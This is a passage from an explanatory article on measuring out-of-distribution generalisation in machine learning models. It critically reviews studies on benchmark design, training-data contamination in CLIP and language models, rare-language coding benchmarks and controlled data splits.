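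The same can happen in medicine. Stanford HAI describes a set of chest X-rays in which images of collapsed lungs often included a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss collapsed lungs in patients who haven't been treated. Testing it at a second hospital won't reveal this if most of that hospital's images of collapsed lungs also show treated patients.

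Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the datasets they examined from WILDS and DomainBed, another benchmark suite, still show accuracy on the line. They call such datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations and identify only a few that are well specified. To build more, they suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can suddenly change how features correlate with outcomes. Colored MNIST is well specified by construction when its test set reverses the link between colour and label.

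If the condition implies that the line disappears, a benchmark with a clear line doesn't meet the condition. But a benchmark without a line may not meet it either. Gaussian noise, for example, weakens the line on CIFAR-10 without reversing the link between any feature and the label.

A benchmark with a line can also be the right test for some purposes. For example, it is a fair guide to next year's accuracy if next year's reviews will differ from this year's in the same mild ways that the benchmark's two domains differ from each other. But it is a poor test of whether a training method has stopped a model from using shortcuts, which many of the methods tested on these benchmarks are meant to do.

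### Searching for examples that break the pattern

A shift may break a shortcut for only some examples, and average accuracy can then hide the failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for the affected examples with a method called OODSelect.

They first record which OOD examples each model gets right. They then choose a size $S$ and look for the $S$ examples on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their in-distribution accuracy:

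$$\min_{s}\; \operatorname{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \mathrm{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j s_j = S,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if example $j$ is in the subset and 0 if it isn't, and both accuracies are on the probit scale. There are far too many subsets to try them all. The method therefore lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, adds a penalty for missing the target size, and improves the values by gradient descent.

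On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, the correlation across models was 0.89 for all the images from a new location. For a subset of 1,000 images, 16% of the total, it was −0.77. The images left out of the subset, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, tended to resemble the training data. The selected images included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared.

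Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. These are the largest subsets with a reversal that they report:

| OOD data | Full size | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic or non-toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from a new collection) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
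| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Anyone who searches through so many possible subsets for a failure can expect to find one. To guard against this, the researchers used some models to choose the subset and others to measure the final correlation. Using different kinds of architecture for the two groups changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusions. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets. It was near zero on the examples that models misclassified most often, so the search wasn't just collecting hard examples.

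These checks suggest that the reversal doesn't depend on the particular models, but the second group of models is scored on the same images that the search selected. New images of the same kind might not show the reversal. To find out, we would need a description of the subset that we could apply to new images. For the chest X-rays there is a partial one, since a label for certain conditions of the lung's lining was more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). For three other datasets, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models propose descriptions, but they concede that the results weren't robust. For example, the PACS subset consists of sketches, but one proposed description of it was "extreme weather conditions".

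The sizes of the subsets are also easy to misread, because a correlation measures how consistently models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on a subset, but not how much worse. Suppose one model scores 80% in-distribution and another scores 90%. On three-quarters of the OOD examples they score 80% and 78%, and on the other quarter they score 50% and 80%. The second model is slightly worse on most of the OOD examples but clearly better on the full set, with 78.5% against 72.5%.

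Even within those three-quarters, the two models might do equally well on nearly every example, with the small difference coming from a few. The search can enlarge a subset by adding examples that barely affect the correlation. The figure of 77% for chest X-rays therefore means that a set of that size can still have a negative correlation overall, not that better models do worse on 77% of the images.

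The result does show that an upward line for a whole test set can hide a downward one for part of it. Salaudeen and colleagues described the upward pattern in their preprint as "often an artifact" of combining different examples, and they accordingly softened this to "can be an artifact" in the conference version.

Selecting images by their distance from the training data would not have found these subsets. When Salaudeen and colleagues used CLIP's features to select the images furthest from the training data, the correlation often stayed positive. The reversal also depends on what the models were trained on. Vision-language models with no training on the source domain had correlations of at least 0.62 on the same subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues don't take this as evidence of robustness, because the source and target images may both have been new to these models, or both familiar.

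Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the usual positive correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a clue to the label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised all the noisy labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. With clean labels the correlation was positive, even though the region was still a clue. It was also positive, though weaker, for networks that hadn't fully memorised the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

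To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use details that are irrelevant to the task. These may have little effect on familiar data, but a shift can change many of them at once. In a simpler linear setting, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger noisy datasets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, since they contained more wrong labels to memorise. Two models tested on the same pair of domains could therefore differ in whether they follow the line because only one was trained on cleaned labels.

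### Comparing OOD scores with each other

To get from kitchen reviews to airline reviews, we need to know how one OOD score relates to another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this directly for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used eight datasets:

- **Used for training:** SNLI, based on image captions, and MNLI, which covers ten genres of written and spoken English. Each model trained on one of these and was tested on the other as OOD data.
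- **Standard tests:** SciTail, based on science exams, WNLI, about what a pronoun refers to, and RTE, a general test.
- **Adversarial tests:** HANS, which targets three simple shortcuts, ANLI, which people wrote to fool models, and PAWS, which scrambles words to make misleading paraphrases.

Researchers designed the last three to be hard, so they are not strictly natural shifts. Boglioni and colleagues removed all examples labelled "neutral" to avoid differences in how the datasets were annotated. That left two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

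They fine-tuned four OPT models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and three OLMo2 models, with 7 to 32 billion, on 32, 64 or 128 examples. Here are the accuracies of the two largest models after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs:

| Test set | OPT 30B, % correct | OLMo2 32B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
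| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B scores 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, which is no better than guessing, so its MNLI score does not show that it learned to judge inference in general. Which model looks better also depends on the test set. OPT and OLMo2 are nearly level on SNLI and MNLI, but OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and OLMo2 leads by 22 on WNLI.

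Scores on two OOD sets may still rise together during training, simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues scored each model at several checkpoints $t$ during fine-tuning. For each OOD test set $d$, they fitted a smooth curve $f^d$ that predicts the OOD score from the in-distribution score, and calculated the residual

$$e^d_t = s^{\text{ood}:d}_t - f^d\big(s^{\text{ind}}_t\big).$$

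This is similar to effective robustness, but the expected score comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of from other models. The partial correlation between test sets $d_1$ and $d_2$ is then the ordinary correlation between their residuals across checkpoints:

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \operatorname{corr}\big(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}\big).$$

Suppose that at one checkpoint the curves predict 80% on MNLI and 60% on PAWS, but the model scores 83% and 57%. The residuals are +3 and −3 points. If the two residuals usually have opposite signs across checkpoints, the partial correlation is negative, even if both scores rise over the whole run.

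Boglioni and colleagues found no clear trend in the partial correlations, though most should be positive if OOD generalisation were a single ability. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations didn't get stronger with model size, and training on SNLI rather than MNLI made little difference. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* also found that the best approaches differed between compositional splits, so the problem isn't confined to changes of domain.

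The study covers only one task, with at most 128 training examples per model. OPT's OOD scores fluctuated during training, so some of its residuals may reflect unstable fine-tuning. Both model families are now old. The researchers couldn't establish whether the pretraining data included the test sets, though they found no sign that the models had memorised the tests outright.

Scores near chance are also a problem, because their residuals may be mostly noise. After training on SNLI, OPT 30B was within three points of chance on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, and 15 of the 21 pairs of OOD test sets include at least one of these three. Such noise can't fully explain the lack of a clear trend, because the OLMo2 models showed no clear trend either, and OLMo2 32B scored above 60% on every test set.

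Finally, the partial correlations compare checkpoints of one model, whereas people usually choose between different models. A test set that poorly predicts which checkpoint will do unexpectedly well elsewhere could still predict which of two very different models is better. However, the large reversals between OPT and OLMo2 show that it doesn't always do so.

### What a single OOD test set can show

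A single test set is enough to refute a general claim. OPT 30B's score on PAWS shows that the fine-tuned model can't judge inference reliably in general, whatever it scores elsewhere. The score doesn't show why the model failed, since PAWS may be difficult even for models trained on it.

A good score supports a much narrower conclusion. If a classifier trained on book reviews correctly labels 88% of a large random sample of kitchen reviews, we can expect about the same accuracy on more reviews from that source, but it may still do badly on some kinds of kitchen review. If one classifier beats another on both book and kitchen reviews, it will probably also do better on airline reviews, as long as the links between words and sentiment stay much the same.

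But suppose the better classifier has learned from book reviews that "unpredictable" is praise, because readers like unpredictable plots. The word may be so rare in kitchen reviews that the mistake hardly affects the classifier's score there. Airline passengers use the same word to complain about departure times, so the mistake could lower the score more on airline reviews.

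## When nobody can say what is new to the model

The mistake about "unpredictable" is easy to trace if the classifier was trained only on book reviews. But if the classifier was built on a pretrained language model, the pretraining data may have included many airline reviews, so a good score on airline reviews need not mean that it generalised from book reviews.

Web-scale pretraining therefore removes the fourth condition for control, even if the experimenter meets the other three. For example, a split with high compound divergence guarantees that the test combinations are rare in the dataset's training half, but they may still be common in the pretraining text.

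To see what we lose, let $c$ be the share of test inputs that are of a kind the training data covered, including pretraining. Let $a_{\text{cov}}$ be the model's accuracy on those inputs and $a_{\text{new}}$ its accuracy on the rest. Its test accuracy is

$$A = c\,a_{\text{cov}} + (1-c)\,a_{\text{new}}.$$

We observe only $A$. A model with $c = 0.9$, $a_{\text{cov}} = 90\%$ and $a_{\text{new}} = 70\%$ would score 88%, and so would a model with $c = 0.1$, $a_{\text{cov}} = 97\%$ and $a_{\text{new}} = 87\%$. The second model generalises much better, but we cannot distinguish the two from the score alone.

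### CLIP without drawings

Networks trained on ImageNet photographs did badly on sketches and paintings, but CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, did well on them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of this success came from sketches and paintings in CLIP's training data.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of contamination. In sample contamination, the training data contain test images or near-copies of them. In domain contamination, the training data contain other images of the same kind, such as different sketches. Earlier work had removed the near-copies and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions, the researchers' word for sketches, paintings, clipart and the like.

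To remove the whole domain, the researchers started with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and dropped near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images. One annotator labelled 19,000 of these as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and images with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. The researchers then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images each classifier selected from a validation set were correctly classified.

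With such a strict threshold, the classifier for natural images found only 41% of those in the validation set, and the one for renditions found 35%. From the full collection, they selected 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition), and left out nearly two-thirds of the images. The researchers also cleaned the test sets, because these were mixed too. Of 1,000 images they labelled from ImageNet-R, which is supposed to contain only renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous.

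They then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other sets of the same size. On the cleaned tests, the average accuracies were:

| Training images (57 million each) | Natural images, % correct | Renditions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural, with 16 million images swapped for renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

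CLIP trained without renditions was 45% as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on a random sample. The ratio was around 40% on most of the individual rendition tests, and it barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, but they had too few rendition-free images to check.

All four models were tested on the same images, so the difficulty of renditions can't explain the gap. The gap is in effect a target drop, measured against a model whose training included the target domain. The model trained on LAION-Natural scored 22.0% on the original, uncleaned tests, so stray photographs in those tests had made the loss look smaller than it was.

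Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe CLIP's OOD generalisation as an illusion, which goes a little too far. Guessing would score well under 1% on these tests, so 17.8% still shows considerable generalisation. Models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, which suggests that training on photographs helps models recognise drawings. Transfer was also limited in the other direction, from LAION-Rendition to natural images.

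The researchers didn't balance the kinds of object in the two subsets, so LAION-Natural might have few examples of things that people mostly draw. This probably explains little of the loss, since the model did as well as the others on photographs of much the same classes. A bigger limitation is that the method needs a training set that anyone can search and two domains that people can tell apart.

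### An unseen domain and an unseen pairing

Removing every rendition takes away the test style and all similar styles at once. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) changed the training data in smaller steps. They asked whether CLIP can recognise a sketch of a lion if it was trained on photographs, paintings and clipart of lions but no sketches of anything, and whether adding sketches of other things helps.

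Their base dataset consisted mostly of photographs, to which they added images from DomainNet in up to five other styles. They picked 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes, including lion, pizza and traffic light, and always tested on images of these 15 in the test style. The model could answer with any of the 345 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Training data, besides photographs | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quick doodles | Sketches |
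|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| The other four styles (unseen domain) | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| The other 330 classes in the test style (unseen pairing) | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| The other four styles and the other 330 classes in the test style (unseen pairing) | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| The same, plus the 15 test classes in the test style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

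With the other styles in training, an unseen pairing was about as hard as an unseen domain. The results were 27.6% for the unseen pairing and 27.4% for the unseen domain on clipart, and 28.1% and 30.1% on sketches. This is surprising, because a model that has seen lions in other styles and sketches of other classes only has to combine the two. More variety in the other styles helped a lot with clipart and sketches, but there was still a gap of 9 to 16 points from the model that had seen the test classes in the test style.

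Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned a shortcut. Every training sketch showed one of 330 classes, so the model could learn that sketches never show the other 15. To test this, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of objects that weren't among the possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 test classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, well above the 30.1% for an unseen domain.

Contamination can therefore raise or lower a model's score, because having seen part of a domain can help or hurt its performance on the rest, depending on which part it saw. This means we can't treat a web-trained model's score on a supposedly new domain as an upper limit on its ability to generalise.

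The experiment also shows how easily researchers can lose track of what is new to the model. When Kempf and colleagues replaced their base dataset with CC12M, a collection of around 10 million web images, the unseen pairing became slightly easier than the unseen domain (48.7% against 46.1% for clipart). They attribute this to the many sketches and clipart images in CC12M, which would mean the model had already seen the supposedly unseen domain. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by filtering those images out, and CC12M is also larger and more varied than the dataset it replaced.

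Few people can afford to retrain a model like CLIP for every domain they want to test. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, tried to make a pretrained CLIP forget DomainNet instead. They trained it until a classifier could hardly tell its features for DomainNet images from those for random noise, and used ordinary captioned images to maintain its general abilities. Its accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on sketches and from 54.2% to 48.8% on ImageNet.

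This workaround assumes that a model that has forgotten a domain behaves like one that never saw it. The remaining 45.5% could come from generalisation or from incomplete forgetting, and the lower ImageNet score means the procedure removed more than the target domain.

Son and colleagues also scored 33 datasets by their distance from ImageNet, and found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet helped less on the more distant ones (a correlation of −0.76). But this distance is measured from the fine-tuning data, so a dataset could be far from ImageNet and still be well covered by CLIP's pretraining.

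### Typing errors in a corpus that had none

Nobody outside a few companies can search the training data of the leading language models. One way round this is to train a small model on a corpus with known contents. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and trained a version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters on it. Because GPT-4 wrote the stories, the researchers expected them to contain no typing errors. (They don't report a count, though a spell-checker could provide one.)

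They then added typos to a share of the words in new stories, with one typo per affected word and no change in the word's length. The model processed text one character at a time, so a typo couldn't also change how the text was split into tokens. The experimenter sets the share of words with typos, so the shifts can be ordered by size in advance, and the training set should contain no such typos.

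To measure the model's response, Suresh and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal state $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large set (here 4,096). It computes feature strengths $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and learns to minimise

$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of $x$, and the second penalises using many features. The number of different features active over a story rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. When every word had a typo, the number was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

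This is a clean result about the model's internal processing. It doesn't tell us how many more mistakes the model makes. To study mistakes, Suresh and colleagues added typos to the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and gave them to larger models. With typos in only 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. (All three are small or old by the standards of late 2026.)

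The larger models' training data are unknown, and web text is full of typos. These drops therefore show that typos hurt performance, but not that this happens because the typos are new to the models. Some typos may also make a question harder for any reader.

We know that the shift is new only for the small model, so to apply the result more widely we have to assume that larger models respond in the same way. We have some reason to doubt this, because Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP did better on an unseen style after training on a greater variety of other styles. If language models are similar, a model trained only on simple, correctly spelt stories may generalise worse than one trained on most of the web.

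### Rare programming languages

Researchers can also keep the large model and test it on material it has probably seen little of. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five programming languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. The benchmark has 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list, and a model can attempt each in any of the five languages.

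GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python, so the problems themselves were easy for these models. In the rare languages, the best score among five models was 11.2%, even though the prompts included documentation for the language.

The low scores need not mean that the languages were new to the models. Sharma and Chopra estimate scarcity from the number of repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that carry a language's tag. Python has 684,596, Brainfuck 2,028, Whitespace 125, Befunge-98 86, Unlambda 25 and Shakespeare 11. A model could still learn a good deal from two thousand repositories. The estimates also depend on the method. An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* reported 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data for these languages than for Python, while the later version reports 340 to 60,000 times fewer repositories, and neither range comes from any model's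 training data.

Scarcity does not explain the scores, because the rarer languages were not consistently harder. The best score was 11.2% in Befunge-98 and 6.2% in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many repositories. No model solved anything in Whitespace, although it is slightly more common than Befunge-98.

These languages are also deliberately awkward, so even a model trained on millions of Brainfuck programs might do worse in Brainfuck than in Python. No such model exists, so we can't separate novelty from difficulty. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge this when they discuss Whitespace, saying that a causal claim would need an invented mini-language, matched for complexity, with varied amounts of exposure in training. Lake and Baroni did something close to this when they varied the number of composed "jump" commands.

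The low scores were soon out of date. In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems in four of the languages to coding agents, which could edit files and run programs as often as they liked before submitting. The results, in percent, were:

| Model and setting | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
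|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, best result in the original benchmark | 0 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 as an agent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 as an agent | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it themselves, which turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. How unfamiliar a task is therefore depends on the model's tools as well as its training data. Sharma and colleagues claim only that these languages are much rarer than mainstream ones, not that they are formally out of distribution.

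Newer models have gone further in another rare language. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (November 2026) gave 16 models the manual for TIS-100, a puzzle game in which players write very short programs for a network of tiny processors. The game scores a program on its speed, its length and the number of processors it uses, and players had spent a decade improving their solutions on a public leaderboard. On 18 of 55 puzzles, the models found 133 solutions that offered a better trade-off than any on the leaderboard.

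The models had no access to the leaderboard during the test, but some of its solutions may well have been in their training data. A program that beats every published one can't be a copy of any of them, so such a result rules out simple recall even when the training data is unknown. It doesn't show how different the new program is from the published ones, which may have supplied most of its tricks.

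### When only performance matters

A company that wants to use a model might reply that none of this matters. If it needs CLIP to recognise sketches, and the version trained on a random sample of LAION gets 39.6% of renditions right, then 39.6% is the relevant figure, because nobody would choose to use the model that gets 17.8%.

The reply is right if the inputs in use will be like the test inputs, and if the test items weren't in the training data. A shop that has tested a classifier on a few hundred new reviews of kitchen products can rely on the score for similar reviews, whether the classifier was trained on book reviews or on a million other kitchen reviews.

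It is wrong if the training data cover the test better than they cover the inputs in use. In one experiment by Kempf and colleagues, CLIP correctly classified 50.7% of quick doodles from the classes it had seen in that style, but 1.7% of those from the 15 classes it had not seen in that style. A company that tested only the familiar classes would have had no warning. If their accuracy on new inputs stayed the same, the two models that both scored 88% at the start of this section would score 70% and 87% on a type of product that neither had seen in training.

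This problem is common in programming. Sharma and colleagues point out that companies often use internal languages, configuration formats and tools that are absent from public code. A high score in Python may reflect the enormous amount of Python in the training data, an advantage that a company's private language lacks. The company would need to test the model on its own code, with the same tools the model will have when deployed.

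## Designs that recover part of the control over natural data

A company that tests a model on its own code learns how often the model fails there, but not which difference from public code causes the failures. To find out, it would have to change one thing and keep the rest the same. Researchers can't set every variable in natural data the way Lake and Baroni could in SCAN, but they can choose how to divide the data, use a program to generate natural-looking images, or put a limit on the harm that unmeasured differences could do.

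### Dividing one collection by length

The easiest way to gain some control is to split one collection into training and test sets, instead of training on one collection and testing on another. In a collection of reviews, for example, all the data then come from the same website and use the same rating system. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation practice, points out that the split determines which form of generalisation a test measures, and that no split is right for every purpose.

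Suppose a site has 10,000 reviews of books and kitchen products. We train a sentiment classifier on reviews of under 50 words, hold some of these back, and test it on the held-back reviews and on the longer ones. The numbers are invented:

| Topic | Short reviews | Long reviews | Accuracy on short, % | Accuracy on long, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,000 | 3,000 | 84 | 80 |
| Kitchen | 5,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 88 |

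The classifier's accuracy falls from 90.7% on short reviews to 82.0% on long ones, a drop of 8.7 points, but within each topic it falls by only 4 points. The overall drop is larger because we also changed the mix of topics when we meant to change only the length. Books make up 17% of the short reviews and 75% of the long ones, and the classifier is less accurate on books.

To correct this, we can keep the classifier and draw a test set of long reviews with the same mix of topics as the short ones, one book review for every five kitchen reviews. There are only 1,000 long kitchen reviews, so we can use 200 of the long book reviews. On these 1,200 reviews the accuracy is 86.7% and the drop is 4.0 points, so more than half of the original drop came from the topic.

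Matching removed 2,800 of the 4,000 long reviews. Matching the star rating and the year as well would divide the table further, and some cells would soon be empty. Researchers can sometimes fill empty cells by editing texts. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses three test sets based on the same 582 biographies, half from each of two classes. A misleading cue goes with its usual class in 95% of the biographies in one set, 5% in another and 50% in the third. The rest of the content stays the same, but some of the texts now differ from what people originally wrote.

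Matching also doesn't control for attributes we haven't listed. The remaining 4 points are still a source drop, so some of them may reflect the difficulty of long reviews.

We can order test sets by length before we test any model. We could train on reviews of under 50 words and test on matched sets of 50 to 100 words, 100 to 200 words, and so on. We could also go from long to short, which may reduce performance by a different amount. *Subgraph Fusion for Generalizing to Out-of-Distribution Links* (2025) uses both directions for models that predict missing links in a network. One split trains on pairs of nodes with few shared neighbours and tests on pairs with many, and another does the reverse.

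A large shift in length may also do no harm. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) presents a library with 31 ways to split a dataset and tests several of them on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. One split, made separately for positive and negative sentences, put sentences averaging 7.2 words in training and 15.3 words in the test. A classifier could tell the two halves apart almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.995, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), yet the sentiment classifier lost 0.0 points compared with a random split. With another split, which tested on the sentences furthest from the average, the loss was 29.1 points.

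### Three splits of the same driving scenes

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, turn this kind of re-splitting into a general recipe. A characterisation function $c$ describes each example, and a splitting function $f$ uses the description to put the example in the "seen" or "unseen" part:

$$c: \mathcal{S} \to \mathcal{E}, \qquad f: \mathcal{E} \to \{\text{seen}, \text{unseen}\}.$$

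In the review example, $c$ counts the words and $f$ applies a cutoff of 50 words. A researcher can replace either function without changing the other.

Navarro and colleagues applied the recipe to about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, a company that runs driverless cars. The models had to predict how a vehicle would move. Besides a random split, there were three controlled ones:

- **BackgroundAgents:** $c$ counts the road users that, according to human annotators, don't affect the car's behaviour. The test takes the 15% of scenes with the most of them, and removes them from those scenes.
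- **EgoSafeShift:** $c$ scores how much danger the car has to anticipate, and the test takes the top 15%.
- **Environments:** $c$ turns the road map into a graph and describes its shape. $f$ groups similar maps and holds out the groups that stand apart most clearly.

The table gives the average change in error from seen to unseen scenes, over five models:

| Split | Error in final position | Error along the path | Collision rate |
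|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | +23.8% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +13.6% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +13.0% | +12.7% | −5.4% |

The random split shows that the changes come from which scenes the other splits hold out, not just from holding scenes out. But the order of the three shifts by severity depends on the metric. EgoSafeShift is the mildest by final position and the worst by collisions. The recipe doesn't provide an order between splits either, since a count of road users and a danger score have no common unit, and Environments has only groups of maps, with no scale.

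Navarro and colleagues argue that the induced shift is the only variation, because the format and quality of the scenes stay the same. They also checked that the number of road users who *do* matter was similar across the BackgroundAgents split. But their results suggest that something else changed. One of the five models is a simple baseline that takes only the car's own past path as input. Removing other road users can't alter that input, yet the model's error in final position rose by 12.3%. The busiest scenes must therefore also differ in how the car itself moves, perhaps because traffic is slower or stops more often there. This difference probably also caused some of the other models' drop in performance.

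The baseline is useful on Environments too, where the held-out maps are mostly long, straight roads. Its error in final position fell by 4.6%, so these scenes may well be easier, while the errors of the other four models rose by 8% to 37%. Here the drop from the seen scenes may understate the harm. (The researchers trained each model only once per split, so small differences could be noise.)

The scenes outside the cut are real, except those with road users removed. The design can't supply anything absent from the collection, such as a new country or a new kind of sensor.

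### Keeping the test set and changing the training set

If all the models take the same test, its difficulty can't explain why one scores lower than another. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, use this design for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned two language models on 30,000 of the 395,000 maths problems in a collection called MetaMathQA, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They picked the 30,000 either at random or by one of three measures of how unusual a problem is for GSM8K:

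$$\text{topic} = \frac{|K \setminus K_G|}{|K \cup K_G|}, \qquad \text{complexity} = \frac{|s-\mu_G|}{\sigma_G}, \qquad \text{answer size} = 1 - P_G(m).$$

Here $K$ is the problem's set of keywords and $K_G$ the 20 most common keywords in GSM8K. The solution has $s$ steps, compared with a mean of $\mu_G$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_G$ in GSM8K, and $P_G(m)$ is the share of GSM8K answers of about the same size $m$. The percentages of test problems solved were:

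| Training problems | Llama2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 64.4 |
| Random selection | 39.1 | 79.2 |
| Selected by topic | 37.5 | 78.6 |
| Selected by complexity | 36.6 | 79.5 |
| Selected by answer size | 38.7 | 79.1 |

The largest loss is 2.6 points, out of the 36.6 that Llama gained from training on randomly selected problems. Selecting problems by complexity harmed Llama the most but did not harm Qwen, so the worst shift again differs between the two models.

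Liang and colleagues conclude that performance is robust to all three shifts, but the shifts may have been mild. MetaMathQA consists of rewritten training problems from GSM8K and one other collection, so even an unusual selection may contain problems closely related to the test problems. Liang and colleagues call the shift "within-family". They also selected on one measure without matching the other two, and the complexity measure treats a solution with far too few steps like one with far too many.

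The paper's synthetic task shows how much more we can conclude when a generator produces the data. A model learned to apply chains of three operations, such as reversing a string of Greek letters or moving its first letter to the end. It solved 99.3% of new three-step chains, 95.7% with five steps, 88.9% with seven and 79.3% with nine. Longer chains give the model more chances to make a mistake, but if each step were as reliable as in the three-step chains and errors were independent, it should still solve $0.993^3 \approx 98\%$ of the nine-step chains. Most of the drop must therefore have another cause. We can't do this calculation for the word problems because their steps aren't interchangeable.

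### A map of contexts

*MetaShift* applies the same design to photographs, and adds a distance. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, started from a collection in which annotators had listed the objects in each picture. They grouped the pictures of each class by context, such as "cat with sink" or "cat with fence", which gave 12,868 sets in 410 classes. Two sets $X$ and $Y$ from the same class are strongly connected if they share many pictures:

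$$\text{overlap}(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}.$$

The result is a graph of contexts. A standard method then gives each set coordinates so that strongly connected sets lie close together. The distance $d$ between two contexts is the distance between their coordinates.

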